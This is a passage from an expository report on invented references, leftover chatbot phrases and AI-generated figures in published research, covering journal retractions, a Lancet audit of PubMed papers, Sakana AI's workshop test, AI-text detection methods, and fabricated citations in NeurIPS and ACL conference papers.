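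Some of the errors credited real work to the wrong people. The editorial paraphrased an article by Melanie Baak and colleagues but attributed the passage to a nonexistent paper, supposedly by Brendan Cantwell of Michigan State University. It also listed Baak's article in the references under four other people's names. A reader who checked only that the title existed would have missed that error.

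Taylor & Francis, the publisher, asked the three authors for more details to verify the references. Their replies did not address its concerns, and it retracted the editorial on 12 November, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). As in Nebraska's *State v. Smith*, unexplained false citations seem to have been enough to prompt action, whatever had produced them.

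| Article | Time from publication to retraction | Who noticed or acted | Known consequences for the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNAS commentary on the ageing brain | Just over 9 months | The journal's editors | Lost the article |
| Hong Kong fertility paper | About 2 months | The professor asked for the retraction | Lost the article; professor left his associate-dean post; student faced discipline |
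| *Journal of Medical Ethics* article by a school pupil | About 8 months | The journal, after concerns about its quality and references | Lost the article; a second paper came under investigation |
| *Journal of Further and Higher Education* editorial | About 6 months | Retraction Watch publicised the errors while the publisher was investigating | Lost the editorial |

These times include both the months before anyone noticed the invented references and the months of investigation. The editorial was retracted nine weeks after Retraction Watch first reported on it. The Hong Kong paper was retracted fastest, probably because its senior author wanted it withdrawn, so the journal had nothing to dispute.

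Only the Hong Kong authors are known to have faced consequences from their employer. A journal can retract an article, but it can't fine an author or refer one for suspension, as a court can with a lawyer. Any further penalty depends on the author's university, and the school pupil didn't have one.

Some publishers have taken much longer than others to retract such papers. In *BERA's delusional, self-serving retraction statement*, Vainker complains that the British Educational Research Association took nine months to retract one paper with 21 fake references. The association retracted 19 articles from its flagship journal in 2026. Times Higher Education's *Retractions ‘must be the start of AI slop clean-up’, says critic* reports Vainker's claim that many more papers with invented references remain in the association's journals.

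### Who finds invented references

Journals have no equivalent of the opposing lawyer in a lawsuit, who has a reason to look up the cases the other side cites. The closest are scholars credited with papers they never wrote. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, found one such reference when Google Scholar automatically alerted him that an article in the *International Dental Journal* had cited his work. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its digital identifier led elsewhere.

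These alerts depend on Google Scholar linking the false reference to a real person's profile, and on that person checking it. People with no stake in the paper have also found false references. A librarian discovered that 12 of 14 references in a Springer Nature article on bowel surgery did not exist, and a reader caught false references in a paper on whistleblowing in the *Journal of Academic Ethics*.

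Journals rarely seem to tell scholars that an article has falsely cited them. But after retracting an article with invented references, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, on 31 March 2026. The editor apologised and told her that she was one of six scholars the article had falsely cited. Richardson told Retraction Watch (*Above and beyond*, 2026) that she suspected most such citations are never discovered.

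An invented reference can credit scholars with a finding they did not make or an opinion they do not hold, and search engines and other authors may then copy it. A retraction notice warns readers of the article, but someone who copied the reference before the retraction has no particular reason to check the article again.

### The *Lancet* audit

Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, regularly uses AI to polish his writing. A journal's staff told him that one citation in a paper he had submitted led to no source. He was "deeply embarrassed", according to a MedPage Today article reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), and began looking for the same error in other people's work. In May 2026 he and four colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* of about 2.5 million biomedical papers.

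beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, which reproduces much of their letter, sets out the method. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full articles, and dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. They contained 125.6 million references, which the team's software processed in four steps.

1. It kept only references that carried a PubMed ID. This left 97.1 million, or 77% of the total. Most of the rest pointed to websites, books and reports that PubMed does not index.
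2. It fetched the official record for each ID and compared it with the reference as printed, using a score for how similar the two texts were. It flagged any clear mismatch.
3. It removed flags caused by garbled files. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then set aside references that seemed only to shorten or misword a real title.
4. It searched for each remaining title in PubMed, Crossref (publishers' register of articles), OpenAlex (a free index of scholarly works) and Google Scholar.

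The team counted a reference as invented if no database held its title, and as a reference error if the work existed but had the wrong identifier. They give the example of a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", whose number belongs to a real paper about people with intellectual disabilities. Someone had carelessly shortened the paper's much longer title.

Under the audit's definition, an invented reference therefore has a real PubMed ID but a title that doesn't exist. Copilot would produce this if it kept the authors' PubMed IDs and made up the rest. The audit did not cover references that cite a real paper for something it doesn't contain, because it never compared references with the sentences they support.

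The software found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold, from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The reported rate rose more than twelvefold, from about four per 10,000 papers to 56.9. The 56.9 figure appears to count references, because one paper in 277 is only 36 per 10,000. The average affected paper also contained more invented references than before.

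Review articles, which summarise other people's research, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that 18 of the 30 references checked in one urology paper were fake, though all of them fitted its narrow surgical subject. Doctors' guidelines often draw on review articles, and a guideline panel may accept a review's account of a study without checking it.

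### How far to trust the audit

Three reviewers independently judged 500 entries without seeing the software's answers. From their verdicts, the team estimated that 91% of the references the software flagged as invented really were (its precision). At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references would be real.

False alarms on this scale would not explain the rise. Spread evenly over 2.5 million papers, 360 false alarms would add about 1.5 per 10,000, a large part of the 2023 rate of about four but a negligible part of the 56.9 in early 2026. Subtracting them from both rates makes the proportional increase larger. False alarms could explain the trend only if the software had become much more error-prone on recent papers, for example because journals changed how they format references.

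The team did not measure recall, the share of invented references that the software finds. Measuring it by hand would have meant looking up about 2.4 million references to collect 100 invented ones, since only about one checked reference in 24,000 turned out to be invented. Planting a few hundred invented references among real ones and counting how many the software caught would have taken less work, though planted examples may be easier to spot than natural ones.

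Without a recall figure, the audit's count is something like a minimum, and the audit left out nearly a quarter of all references. The PubMed IDs in these files may come from software at the publisher or the archive that tries to match each reference to a known paper, rather than from the authors. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that wholly invented references are therefore the least likely to have an ID and the most likely to have been left out. The reader also cited a 2025 materials-science paper with at least nine apparent fakes, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The audit could not have included it because its journal isn't in PubMed.

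A second estimate supports the idea of an undercount. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software, to examine just over 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, covering all subjects. The software ranked them by risk, and *Nature*'s reporters looked up the references in the 100 most suspicious. Of those, 65 had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist. That is about one in 62 of all the publications, more than seven times the audit's rate for the same year.

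The difference may come partly from the wider range of subjects and partly from the references without PubMed IDs. Naddaf and Quill extrapolate to more than 110,000 affected publications in 2025, a rough guess based on five publishers. Their method also missed some, since the software rated a few hundred more publications as having some risk of invented citations and the reporters checked only the top 100. Of those 100, 22 had only genuine references, and the reporters could not reach a conclusion on another 13.

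Neither study proves that AI wrote the references. Topaz and his colleagues list paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of ready-made articles, as another possible source. Two people co-authored eleven papers in one surgical journal, which together contained 15 invented references. The audit also suggests that the increase came in mid-2024 because papers take 100 to 200 days to reach publication. That delay alone would put the first effects of ChatGPT in mid-2023, so the later jump must also reflect wider use of such tools among researchers.

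Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, called the findings serious but wanted far more detail about the method. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University called the analysis "simplistic" because it gives a passing reference the same weight as one that supports a paper's conclusion. He thinks AI-generated citations that are inaccurate or biased, but not wholly invented, are a bigger problem, and that nobody can yet detect them at scale.

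### Almost no corrections

At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted, which means publishers had acted on about 45. This figure somewhat overstates publishers' negligence. Invented references were most common in the newest papers, and a journal could hardly have investigated an article from January 2026 by mid-February, since even PNAS took nine months over a case with a confession. Publishers may also not have known about most of the cases.

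Topaz told Retraction Watch that the false references already in print will remain there even if AI models stop producing them. He and his colleagues want publishers to screen their back catalogues, and research-integrity databases to record invented references as a separate category. They also want warnings included in the data that indexing services distribute, so that a reader who finds an affected paper through a search engine sees the warning.

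### Retraction or correction

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance most large publishers follow, treats retraction as a way to correct the literature, not as a punishment. Its guidelines advise editors to retract an article if there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or if someone compromised the peer review. They advise against retraction if the main findings still hold and a correction can fix the errors. On that basis, the manipulated review alone would have justified retracting the pupil's article.

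Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of the medical journals *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue for a stricter approach in a commentary published with the audit. They say journals should retract a paper with an invented reference, because its authors "incur responsibility for the entire content of that paper". They hope that more retractions would make other researchers check their references. Their rule is also quick to apply, since an editor only has to confirm that the reference does not exist.

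An invented reference shows that at least one author cited something nobody had read, so readers may reasonably wonder what else in the paper nobody checked. Cabanac compares a paper with such citations to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts". Instead of automatic retraction, he wants the publisher to promptly issue an expression of concern, a notice warning readers that a paper is in doubt, and then decide whether to correct or retract the paper.

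David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision to retract a paper should depend on what the invented reference does in it, and Topaz agrees. In the audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, and Topaz believes many were honest mistakes. He would retract the urology paper with 18 invented references but correct papers in which the false references are incidental. If they are incidental in all of the 91%, about 2,560 papers would need a correction and about 250 would need closer review.

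A hospital team might run a careful drug trial on 400 patients but cite a non-existent survey in the opening paragraph to show that the disease is common. Under Bauchner and Rivara's rule, the journal would retract the trial. Researchers who pool trial results would then normally drop it, and doctors would lose sound evidence about the drug because of a sentence that had no effect on the results. That is a large loss to accept in order to teach other authors to check their references.

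An article that reviews other people's studies uses its references as evidence. Resnik and Hosseini argued in a March 2026 paper that an invented citation in a review or a bibliometric study (one that analyses publications themselves) can amount to data fabrication when it directly supports the conclusions. The PNAS commentary also had no data of its own, though it was not a systematic review. Once most of its references proved false, readers had no way to check what it reported about the brain.

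The case for correcting the PNAS commentary was that its authors apparently still had the PubMed IDs, so they could have rebuilt the reference list in an afternoon with the papers they had meant to cite. A journal could test for this by asking authors which real work each invented reference was meant to be. Authors who can answer at once have a formatting problem, but those who have to look for a paper that fits the sentence wrote it without a source. The publisher of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* asked the journal's editors roughly this question, and they could not answer it.

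In March the journal changed the reference to Cabanac's 2021 preprint in the dental paper he had reported. Brett Duane, one of the authors, said that they had used ChatGPT to suggest relevant works and had checked them all, and that this "corrupted citation" had slipped in during drafting without affecting the conclusions. The reference now leads to a real document, but doubts remain because ChatGPT had proposed it and Cabanac had not expected to see his work on spotting fabricated papers in an article about dental practices' carbon emissions.

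Publishers already apply something close to Topaz's approach, but unevenly. Springer Nature's research-integrity director, Chris Graf, says it corrects a paper if the authors can document where the error arose, for example in a translation tool, and show that the rest is reliable. More often, he says, the references are a sign of wider problems with the content. *Biology of Sport*, a Polish journal, will correct papers by its own editor-in-chief that cite non-existent works, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. The editor denies using AI. It is hard to see a common standard between his case and that of the education journal's editors, though his papers may contain findings that hold up without a few references, while an editorial has no findings.

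### Is it misconduct?

Bauchner treats inventing references as research misconduct that deserves a serious penalty. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, does not consider every false reference misconduct. She told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that universities, not journals, should decide whether it occurred. The PNAS commentary cited nonexistent papers unintentionally, and its authors say they meant to cite real ones.

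US federal rules on research misconduct cover recklessness as well as intent, and an author who knows that chatbots invent references and checks none of them may be reckless. Ignorance of this risk becomes a weaker excuse each year, as it does for lawyers. But an investigator has to show that the author used AI or knew of the risk, and a false reference alone may not prove either. *Broken citation or academic misconduct?* (Times Higher Education, 2026) advises checking suspicious references before assuming misconduct, because people, software and publishing platforms can all introduce errors. Sweden's national misconduct committee dismissed a case over alleged invented references in a book by a professor of responsible AI, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

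### Stricter before publication than after

Several journals have begun checking references before they accept a paper. The *Science* journals told the news site STAT that they use automated tools and have found no invented references in their published papers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also have tools to verify citations. PLOS was still exploring its options in May 2026.

Authors caught before publication often fare worse than those whose papers are already published. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain invented references. Taylor & Francis sends them back, and usually rejects them if the bad references are more than a small proportion or undermine the whole manuscript. Alison Johnston, who co-edits one of its journals, the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references,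 and does not let the authors resubmit the work there. The preprint server arXiv threatens offenders with a one-year ban.

It makes sense to be strict early, because rejecting a manuscript doesn't harm readers and the authors can usually publish a corrected version elsewhere. But if Johnston spots one invented reference in time, she bars the author from her journal, while a paper whose reviewers missed the same error will almost certainly stay published and uncorrected, based on the audit's figures.

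## Papers published with chatbot text or AI-made figures in them

Some traces of AI are obvious to anyone who opens a paper, whereas readers have to look up an invented reference to discover that it is false. In early 2024, two journals published papers that became well known for containing such obvious traces.

### A rat and a chatbot's reply

On 13 February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review of research on sperm stem cells by three researchers from Xi'an, China. One figure was a cartoon rat with a penis taller than its body and labels such as "testtomcels" and "dck", according to Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*. Three more figures supposedly showed signalling pathways in cells. The authors had credited Midjourney, an AI image generator, beside the rat.

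Readers complained, and Frontiers retracted the paper three days after publishing it. Its notice, *Retraction* (2024), mentions concerns about the AI-generated figures but says the article was retracted because it did not meet the journal's standards of "editorial and scientific rigor".

In its *Frontiers statement concerning the article "Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells"* (2024), the publisher admitted that one reviewer had objected to the figures and asked for changes. The authors never responded, and the journal published the paper anyway. Guo, Dong and Hao (2024), *Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells in relation to JAK/STAT signaling pathway*, went from submission to acceptance in 41 days, according to the dates printed on the article. Frontiers apologised and promised to investigate why its process had failed, but does not appear to have published the result.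 A rule that editors cannot accept an article while a reviewer's objection is unanswered would have stopped this paper without AI-detection software.

The other paper, on a component of lithium batteries, appeared in *Surfaces and Interfaces*, an Elsevier journal. Its introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Readers shared the opening widely online, and the journal eventually retracted the paper. Elsevier lets authors use AI for writing if they declare it, and these authors had not.

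Nobody at the journal had deleted the opening sentence, which would have taken seconds. Elsevier does not appear to have announced any change to its checks afterwards. Another of its journals, *Radiology Case Reports*, had published an article about a four-month-old girl's surgical injury. One sentence in it broke off and was followed by a chatbot's apology that, as an AI language model, it had no access to patient data. The journal removed the article. According to its notice, the undeclared AI use had broken the rules but was not the reason for the removal.

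### Searching for leftover phrases

People had been finding such phrases since 2023. Early versions of ChatGPT had a button labelled "Regenerate response", and authors who copied an answer sometimes copied the label too. Guillaume Cabanac, the Toulouse computer scientist who later found his own work falsely cited, searched for the label in published papers. By October 2023 he had posted more than 30 examples on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Signs of undeclared ChatGPT use in papers mounting* (2023). He wondered how the label had got past the co-authors, editors, reviewers and typesetters.

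404 Media's *Scientific Journals Are Publishing Papers With AI-Generated Text* reports that a Google Scholar search for "As of my last knowledge update" returned 115 results, though some may be papers about chatbots that quote the phrase. Retraction Watch's *Papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing* lists 92 papers, one of them twice. It also lists two peer reviews, so at least some reviewers were pasting in chatbot text too.

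Alex Glynn, who teaches research literacy at the University of Louisville, runs Academ-AI, the largest collection of such publications. In August 2025 it held 772 examples (633 journal articles, 111 conference papers and 28 books or chapters), according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Use in Academic Papers* (2025). It excludes preprints and theses.

In late 2024 Glynn analysed the first 500 examples and checked what the publishers had done about them. Almost half mentioned the date when the chatbot's knowledge ended, and nearly a third used a phrase like "Certainly, here is".

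| What the publisher did | Papers out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Retracted the paper | 6 |
| Corrected it with a public notice | 5 |
| Changed it without a notice | 5, one of which later got a notice |
| Nothing visible | 485 |

The six retractions include the rat paper and the battery paper, so publicity probably had a large influence on which papers journals acted on. Retractions took a median of 50 days and corrections 120. Glynn later extended the analysis to 768 examples and again found that publishers had corrected very few. Some journals may never have heard about the problem, but PubPeer comments and Glynn's site are public.

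The corrections were often poor. A review of a cholesterol treatment for COVID-19 appeared with a chatbot's disclaimer in it. The journal published a notice declaring the use of AI but left the chatbot's text in the article. A Sage journal announced that it had added a disclosure to an article's acknowledgements, but Glynn found none there. Only one of the five corrections brought the article into line with the publisher's policy. A retraction notice for a paper on soil pollution referred only to "nonstandard phrases" and did not mention AI.

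Glynn also found that the journals in his collection charge authors higher fees and are cited more often than other journals. He sees this as a paradox, because these journals should be able to afford careful editing. One possible explanation is that more people read them, so someone is more likely to notice and report a stray phrase.

A leftover chatbot phrase can also reveal more serious faults. "Regenerate response" appeared in the reference list of a *PLOS ONE* paper on blended learning, which prompted a check of the whole list. Of the 76 references, 18 appeared not to exist. The authors said they had used only Grammarly, a writing assistant, but the journal retracted the paper.

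### Changes without notice

Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature*, gave the name "stealth correction" to a change that a publisher makes to a published article without telling readers. They found 131 cases, according to Chemistry World's *‘Stealth corrections’ uncovered in scientific journals, raising transparency concerns*. The count reached 163 in Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026), *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*. Most of these changes, which include new author names, replaced images and altered editorial records, had nothing to do with AI.

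Of the 32 new cases, 19 came from the publisher MDPI. It had moved 16 articles out of special issues whose editors were also among the authors, which lowered the share of such articles below the limit set by an important index of open-access journals. MDPI denies that this counts as a stealth correction, and Aquarius and colleagues have found no recent examples from it. Elsevier had told them that it does not correct articles without a formal notice, but they then found three Elsevier articles in which someone had replaced an image without one. Elsevier retracted all three, between 4 and 12 months after readers noticed.

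These are only the cases somebody happened to spot, usually by comparing two copies of the same article. The team expects there are many more and wants publishers' systems to log every change publicly.

Silent changes are especially harmful when the text came from a chatbot, because deleting "Regenerate response" removes the one visible sign that a language model wrote part of the paper. The rest of the model's text remains, and later readers have no reason to check the references or the claims. The journal *Information Fusion* first altered a review of emotion-recognition software without notice, but then published an editor's note, the only correction that Glynn judged adequate.

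### Sakana AI's test at a conference workshop

A paper without leftover chatbot phrases can get through review even when AI wrote all of it. The Tokyo company Sakana AI tested this in 2025 with the organisers' permission. Its system, The AI Scientist, proposes a research idea, writes the code, runs the experiments on a computer, and writes the paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*).

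The team submitted three papers to a workshop on the limitations of deep learning at ICLR, the machine-learning conference. The workshop welcomed negative results. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones. People chose the general topic and picked the most promising output at each stage, but did not edit the papers. The team and the organisers had agreed beforehand to withdraw all three after the review, whatever the scores, because the field had not decided whether to publish such work.

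One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. It reported a failed attempt to make neural networks better at combining things they had learned. The other two papers scored too low for acceptance. The organisers told the team that they would very probably have accepted the first paper, but they skipped the last stage of review, in which they could still have rejected it.

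The result is less impressive because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main ICLR conference accepted 32%. At the workshop's average rate, about two of the three papers would have been accepted. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, called the results "a bit misleading", according to EMEA Tribune's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*. Sakana AI's own researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. In *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the company also admitted to "embarrassing citation errors". The cited sources were real, but the system sometimes credited the wrong one. For instance, it credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 work instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it.

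Still, reviewers who had been warned scored a machine's paper higher than most of the papers submitted by people. Lu and colleagues also found that the system's papers improved steadily with each generation of language model, so newer models would probably do better than the one they used in 2025.

They also built an automated reviewer and compared its verdicts with the conference's real decisions. On papers from 2025 it scored 66% on a measure that gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, where guessing would score about 50%. Human reviewers had scored the same 66% in an earlier study of how often two panels agree. But the software would have accepted about half of the papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17% for the human panel.

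### How software estimates whether AI wrote a text

Some methods estimate how much AI text there is in a large collection of papers. They rely on words that language models overuse. In PubMed, "delve" appeared 349 times in 2020 and 2,847 times in 2023, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* (2024). Let $p$ be the share of human-written abstracts that contain such a word, measured before ChatGPT existed, and $q$ the share of AI-edited ones, measured by having a model edit some. If a fraction $\alpha$ of today's abstracts are AI-edited, the share that contain the word will be

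$$f = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{f-p}{q-p}.$$

Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human abstracts, 11% of AI-edited ones and 3% of this year's. Then $\alpha$, the AI-edited share of this year's abstracts, is 20%. Researchers combine many words, which makes the estimate steadier. *New Study* (2025), a post on a City University of New York blog, reports on research that found more AI-modified text in computer science than in other fields.

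The same numbers are much weaker evidence against any one author. Of 1,000 abstracts, 200 are AI-edited, and 22 of those contain the word, as do 8 of the other 800. An editor who treated the word as proof of AI editing would be wrong about 8 of the 30 abstracts that contain it.

Software for judging a single document usually measures how predictable the writing is. A language model reads the text and calculates the probability of each word given the words before it. The average surprise over $n$ words is

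$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

Language models tend to choose likely words, such as "suggest" rather than "whisper" after "The results of this study", so a text made up mostly of likely words looks machine-written. Some programs check for this, while others learn the difference from large sets of human and AI samples. Both kinds produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be for a text to count as AI. A lower threshold finds more AI text but also produces more false alarms.

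People who write in a second language are at particular risk. They tend to use common words and set phrases, which lowers $s$, and scientific prose is already formulaic. They also have more reason to use AI to translate or polish their own work, so a flag may be right about the wording but mislead readers about who did the research.

Error rates measured on raw chatbot output are also a poor guide to how well detectors work on text that an author has edited. Glynn doubts that people or software, even together, can reliably tell AI text from human text. He expects language models to improve alongside the detectors, and authors can delete the obvious phrases. He worries that once these phrases become well known, careless authors will spend their time hiding their use of AI rather than checking what it wrote.

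### Why a score seldom leads to a retraction

Anyone can read the first sentence of the battery paper, but nobody can check a detector's score that directly because there is no record of how the author wrote the text. If an author denies using AI, neither the author nor the editor has a good way to prove whether the denial is true.

Even knowing for certain that a chatbot helped write a paper would usually settle very little. COPE's guidelines recommend retraction when findings are unreliable, and using a chatbot to write up an experiment does not change its results. Nearly all of the 5,114 journals in a survey allow AI for writing and editing, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed*. A high score from an AI detector could therefore show at most that an author had failed to declare something the journal permits. Some journals don't require authors to declare light editing,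 and nobody has defined where light editing ends.

Failing to declare AI use is also extremely common. For *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025), He and Bu searched the full text of 164,579 publications and found that only about 0.1% declared any AI use. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) reports that their wider analysis of more than 5.2 million papers found a steep rise in AI-assisted writing in every field, especially physics. A publisher that retracted every undeclared case would withdraw a large part of its recent output. He and Bu suggest that authors don't disclose AI use because they fear that reviewers will doubt their originality or judge them more harshly.

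Glynn told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, that these findings are not an argument for detection software. He wants publishers to remove the exemptions for light editing and to retract clear cases faster. His model is the handling of conflicts of interest, which journals and funders once treated as disqualifying but now mostly ask researchers to declare, penalising those who don't. He argues that if journals acted on every leftover chatbot phrase, even dishonest authors would have a reason to declare AI use, because they could not be sure they had removed every trace.

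Screening for leftover chatbot phrases would work better on careless authors than on careful ones, who leave none behind. The rat paper also shows that declaring AI use does not make the content sound, so journals would still have to check declared material.

Publishers' reluctance has exceptions. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) links to a report that journals had retracted more than 200 Korean papers over AI use, many times the number of retractions in Glynn's sample. By contrast, Retraction Watch also noted that a philosophy journal had deliberately published a largely AI-written article.

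### Disclosure in mathematics

Some mathematicians are pressing their colleagues to declare their use of AI. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026), a professor at Ghent University, describes opening every new preprint in two areas of mathematics during one week in September. De Bie noted which ones had a statement about AI and wrote to some of their authors to remind them to report their methods properly.

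A bare statement that the authors used AI gives a reviewer little help. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, urges journals and conferences to require detailed disclosures. The essay opens with its own, which names the model used, lists its tasks, such as finding legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and states that a person wrote all the text. A reviewer of that essay would know to check the references first.

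## NeurIPS 2025: invented references found in accepted conference papers

In most sciences, researchers present early results at conferences and publish finished work in journals. In computer science, the main conferences also publish finished work. Authors submit complete papers by a deadline, volunteer experts review them, and the organisers publish the accepted ones as proceedings. Universities and companies count these papers when they hire. NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious conferences in machine learning, received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted about a quarter of them. It had received 9,467 in 2020.

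### GPTZero's scan of the accepted papers

The conference met in San Diego in December 2025. The next month GPTZero, which makes software that detects AI writing, published a list of 100 invented references from 53 accepted papers. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues explain in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* that they scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers, so about one in 91 of the scanned papers was on the list. Their software flagged any reference it could not find on the web or in academic databases, and a person checked the flags. Three to five reviewers had read each paper.

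GPTZero sells the software it used, so it gains from finding many errors. Its definition of an invented reference is broad, covering both works that do not exist and real works whose authors or titles a language model seems to have altered. One entry cites a real paper on testing models' reasoning but omits two authors, adds another and names the wrong conference. A reader could still find the paper in seconds. Another entry gives the author of a computer graphics article as "Why Physically-Based Rendering", which looks more like a database error than a chatbot's invention.

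Still, the company published each listed reference with a note on what is wrong with it, so anyone can check the list. Most entries are plainly false. The list may be incomplete, since Shmatko and colleagues write that they found "hundreds" of invented references but show 100. They say the tool catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations but do not explain how they measured this.

Some of the false references may have entered the papers after review, since NeurIPS authors revise their accepted papers and upload the final versions themselves. But reviewers do miss invented references. In an earlier scan of 300 papers under review at ICLR, GPTZero confirmed 50 cases, some of them in papers that reviewers had given an average of 8 out of 10. The rate of confirmed cases was much higher than at NeurIPS, though the 300 papers may not have been typical, and submissions include weak papers that reviewers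 later reject.

### How the references were put together

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester classed 66 of the 100 references as wholly invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Of the rest, four had a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper, two were unfilled templates, and one had a plausible title that its supposed author never used. Ansari classified the references alone, relying on GPTZero's notes, and admits that the line between invented and mixed references can be unclear.

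Two of the mixed references show how misleading they can be.

| Part of the reference | "A benchmark model for power system stability controls" | "DeepFM: a factorization-machine based neural network for CTR prediction" |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Nine real people who published a paper together in 2020 | Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who are real but did not write this paper |
| Title | False | Real |
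| Where published | Wrong journal, volume and pages | ICLR, where Kingma and Ba published a different paper |
| Year | 2020, which is right for the nine authors | 2015, which is right for Kingma and Ba's own paper |

A reviewer who searched for the first title would find nothing, but a search for the second would find a real paper, and the reviewer might stop there. Specialists would probably recognise the authors' names in both. To catch the second error, a checker has to confirm that all the details belong to the same work. The *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers would not have counted the second reference as invented, because its title exists.

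Other references were obviously false even without a search. One paper cited two works by "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another cited "John Doe and Jane Smith". Either nobody read these reference lists, or those who did saw no need to object.

Ansari traced one invented reference to an earlier preprint. The preprint and the NeurIPS paper both present a method called NFL-BA, so they look like two versions of the same project, and the authors probably copied their own reference list. This is simpler and more likely than Ansari's suggestion that a language model learned the reference from the preprint and repeated it. The authors had corrected the reference in later versions of the preprint, but the false one still reached the proceedings.

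Another paper's authors told GPTZero which work they had meant to cite, and the company added the correct reference to its page. The reference printed in the paper had the right first author but the wrong co-authors, title, year and identifier.

### How NeurIPS responded

Goldman (2026), in the *Fortune* article *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, quotes the NeurIPS board's reply. The board said that reviewers had been told in 2025 to flag invented references, and that working out what the findings meant would take much more effort. It said that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of AI, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". As an example, it described an author who describes a real paper to a chatbot and asks for a formatted reference.

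The board did not announce that it would correct or remove any of the 53 papers, and does not appear to have done so since. In its policy for 2025 papers, NeurIPS had reserved the right to revoke a paper's publication status, even after the conference. The policy's examples of violations included using references from a language model without checking that they were correct and existed.

The board's example is realistic, since the retracted PNAS commentary apparently started from real papers too. But only the NeurIPS authors can say whether it applies to them, and the board did not say it had asked any of them.

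### Other conferences

Invented references have also become more common at conferences on language processing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the field's main conferences, and their workshops. Software compared the titles of cited works with databases and flagged 2,950 papers. The researchers then looked up the suspicious references by hand and found at least one invented reference in 295 of those papers.

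Of the 295 papers, 20 were from 2024 and 275 were from 2025, a rise from 0.28% of papers to 2.59%. EMNLP, the last of the 2025 meetings, had 154, or 3.7% of its papers, and 105 of those were in the main programme or its companion volume, Findings, rather than in workshops. The true numbers are probably higher, because the software checked only references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv.

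Sakai and colleagues also found that an invented reference does not prove that the person citing it used AI. Google Scholar listed a nonexistent paper on tricking chatbots, supposedly from ACL 2024, and at least two papers have cited it. Someone who copied that entry into a reference list would have cited an invented work without using a chatbot, though also without reading the paper.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) looked for invented references in a smaller field, research on teaching computing, for *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference. They found 3 in the 2025 proceedings of the field's main annual symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, where 2.3% of papers had at least one. The numbers are small, but the researchers counted only references with provably false details that repeated searches could not match to a real work. The researchers, who include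 Andrew Luxton-Reilly, also found a 2025 paper from a related conference that credits a nonexistent study to "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly".

They also examined 828 references whose listed authors did not match the publisher's records. In 229 of these, the printed paper was correct and the publisher's digital copy of the reference list was wrong, so software that read only the digital copy would have attributed the error to the paper's authors.

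### What changed for 2026

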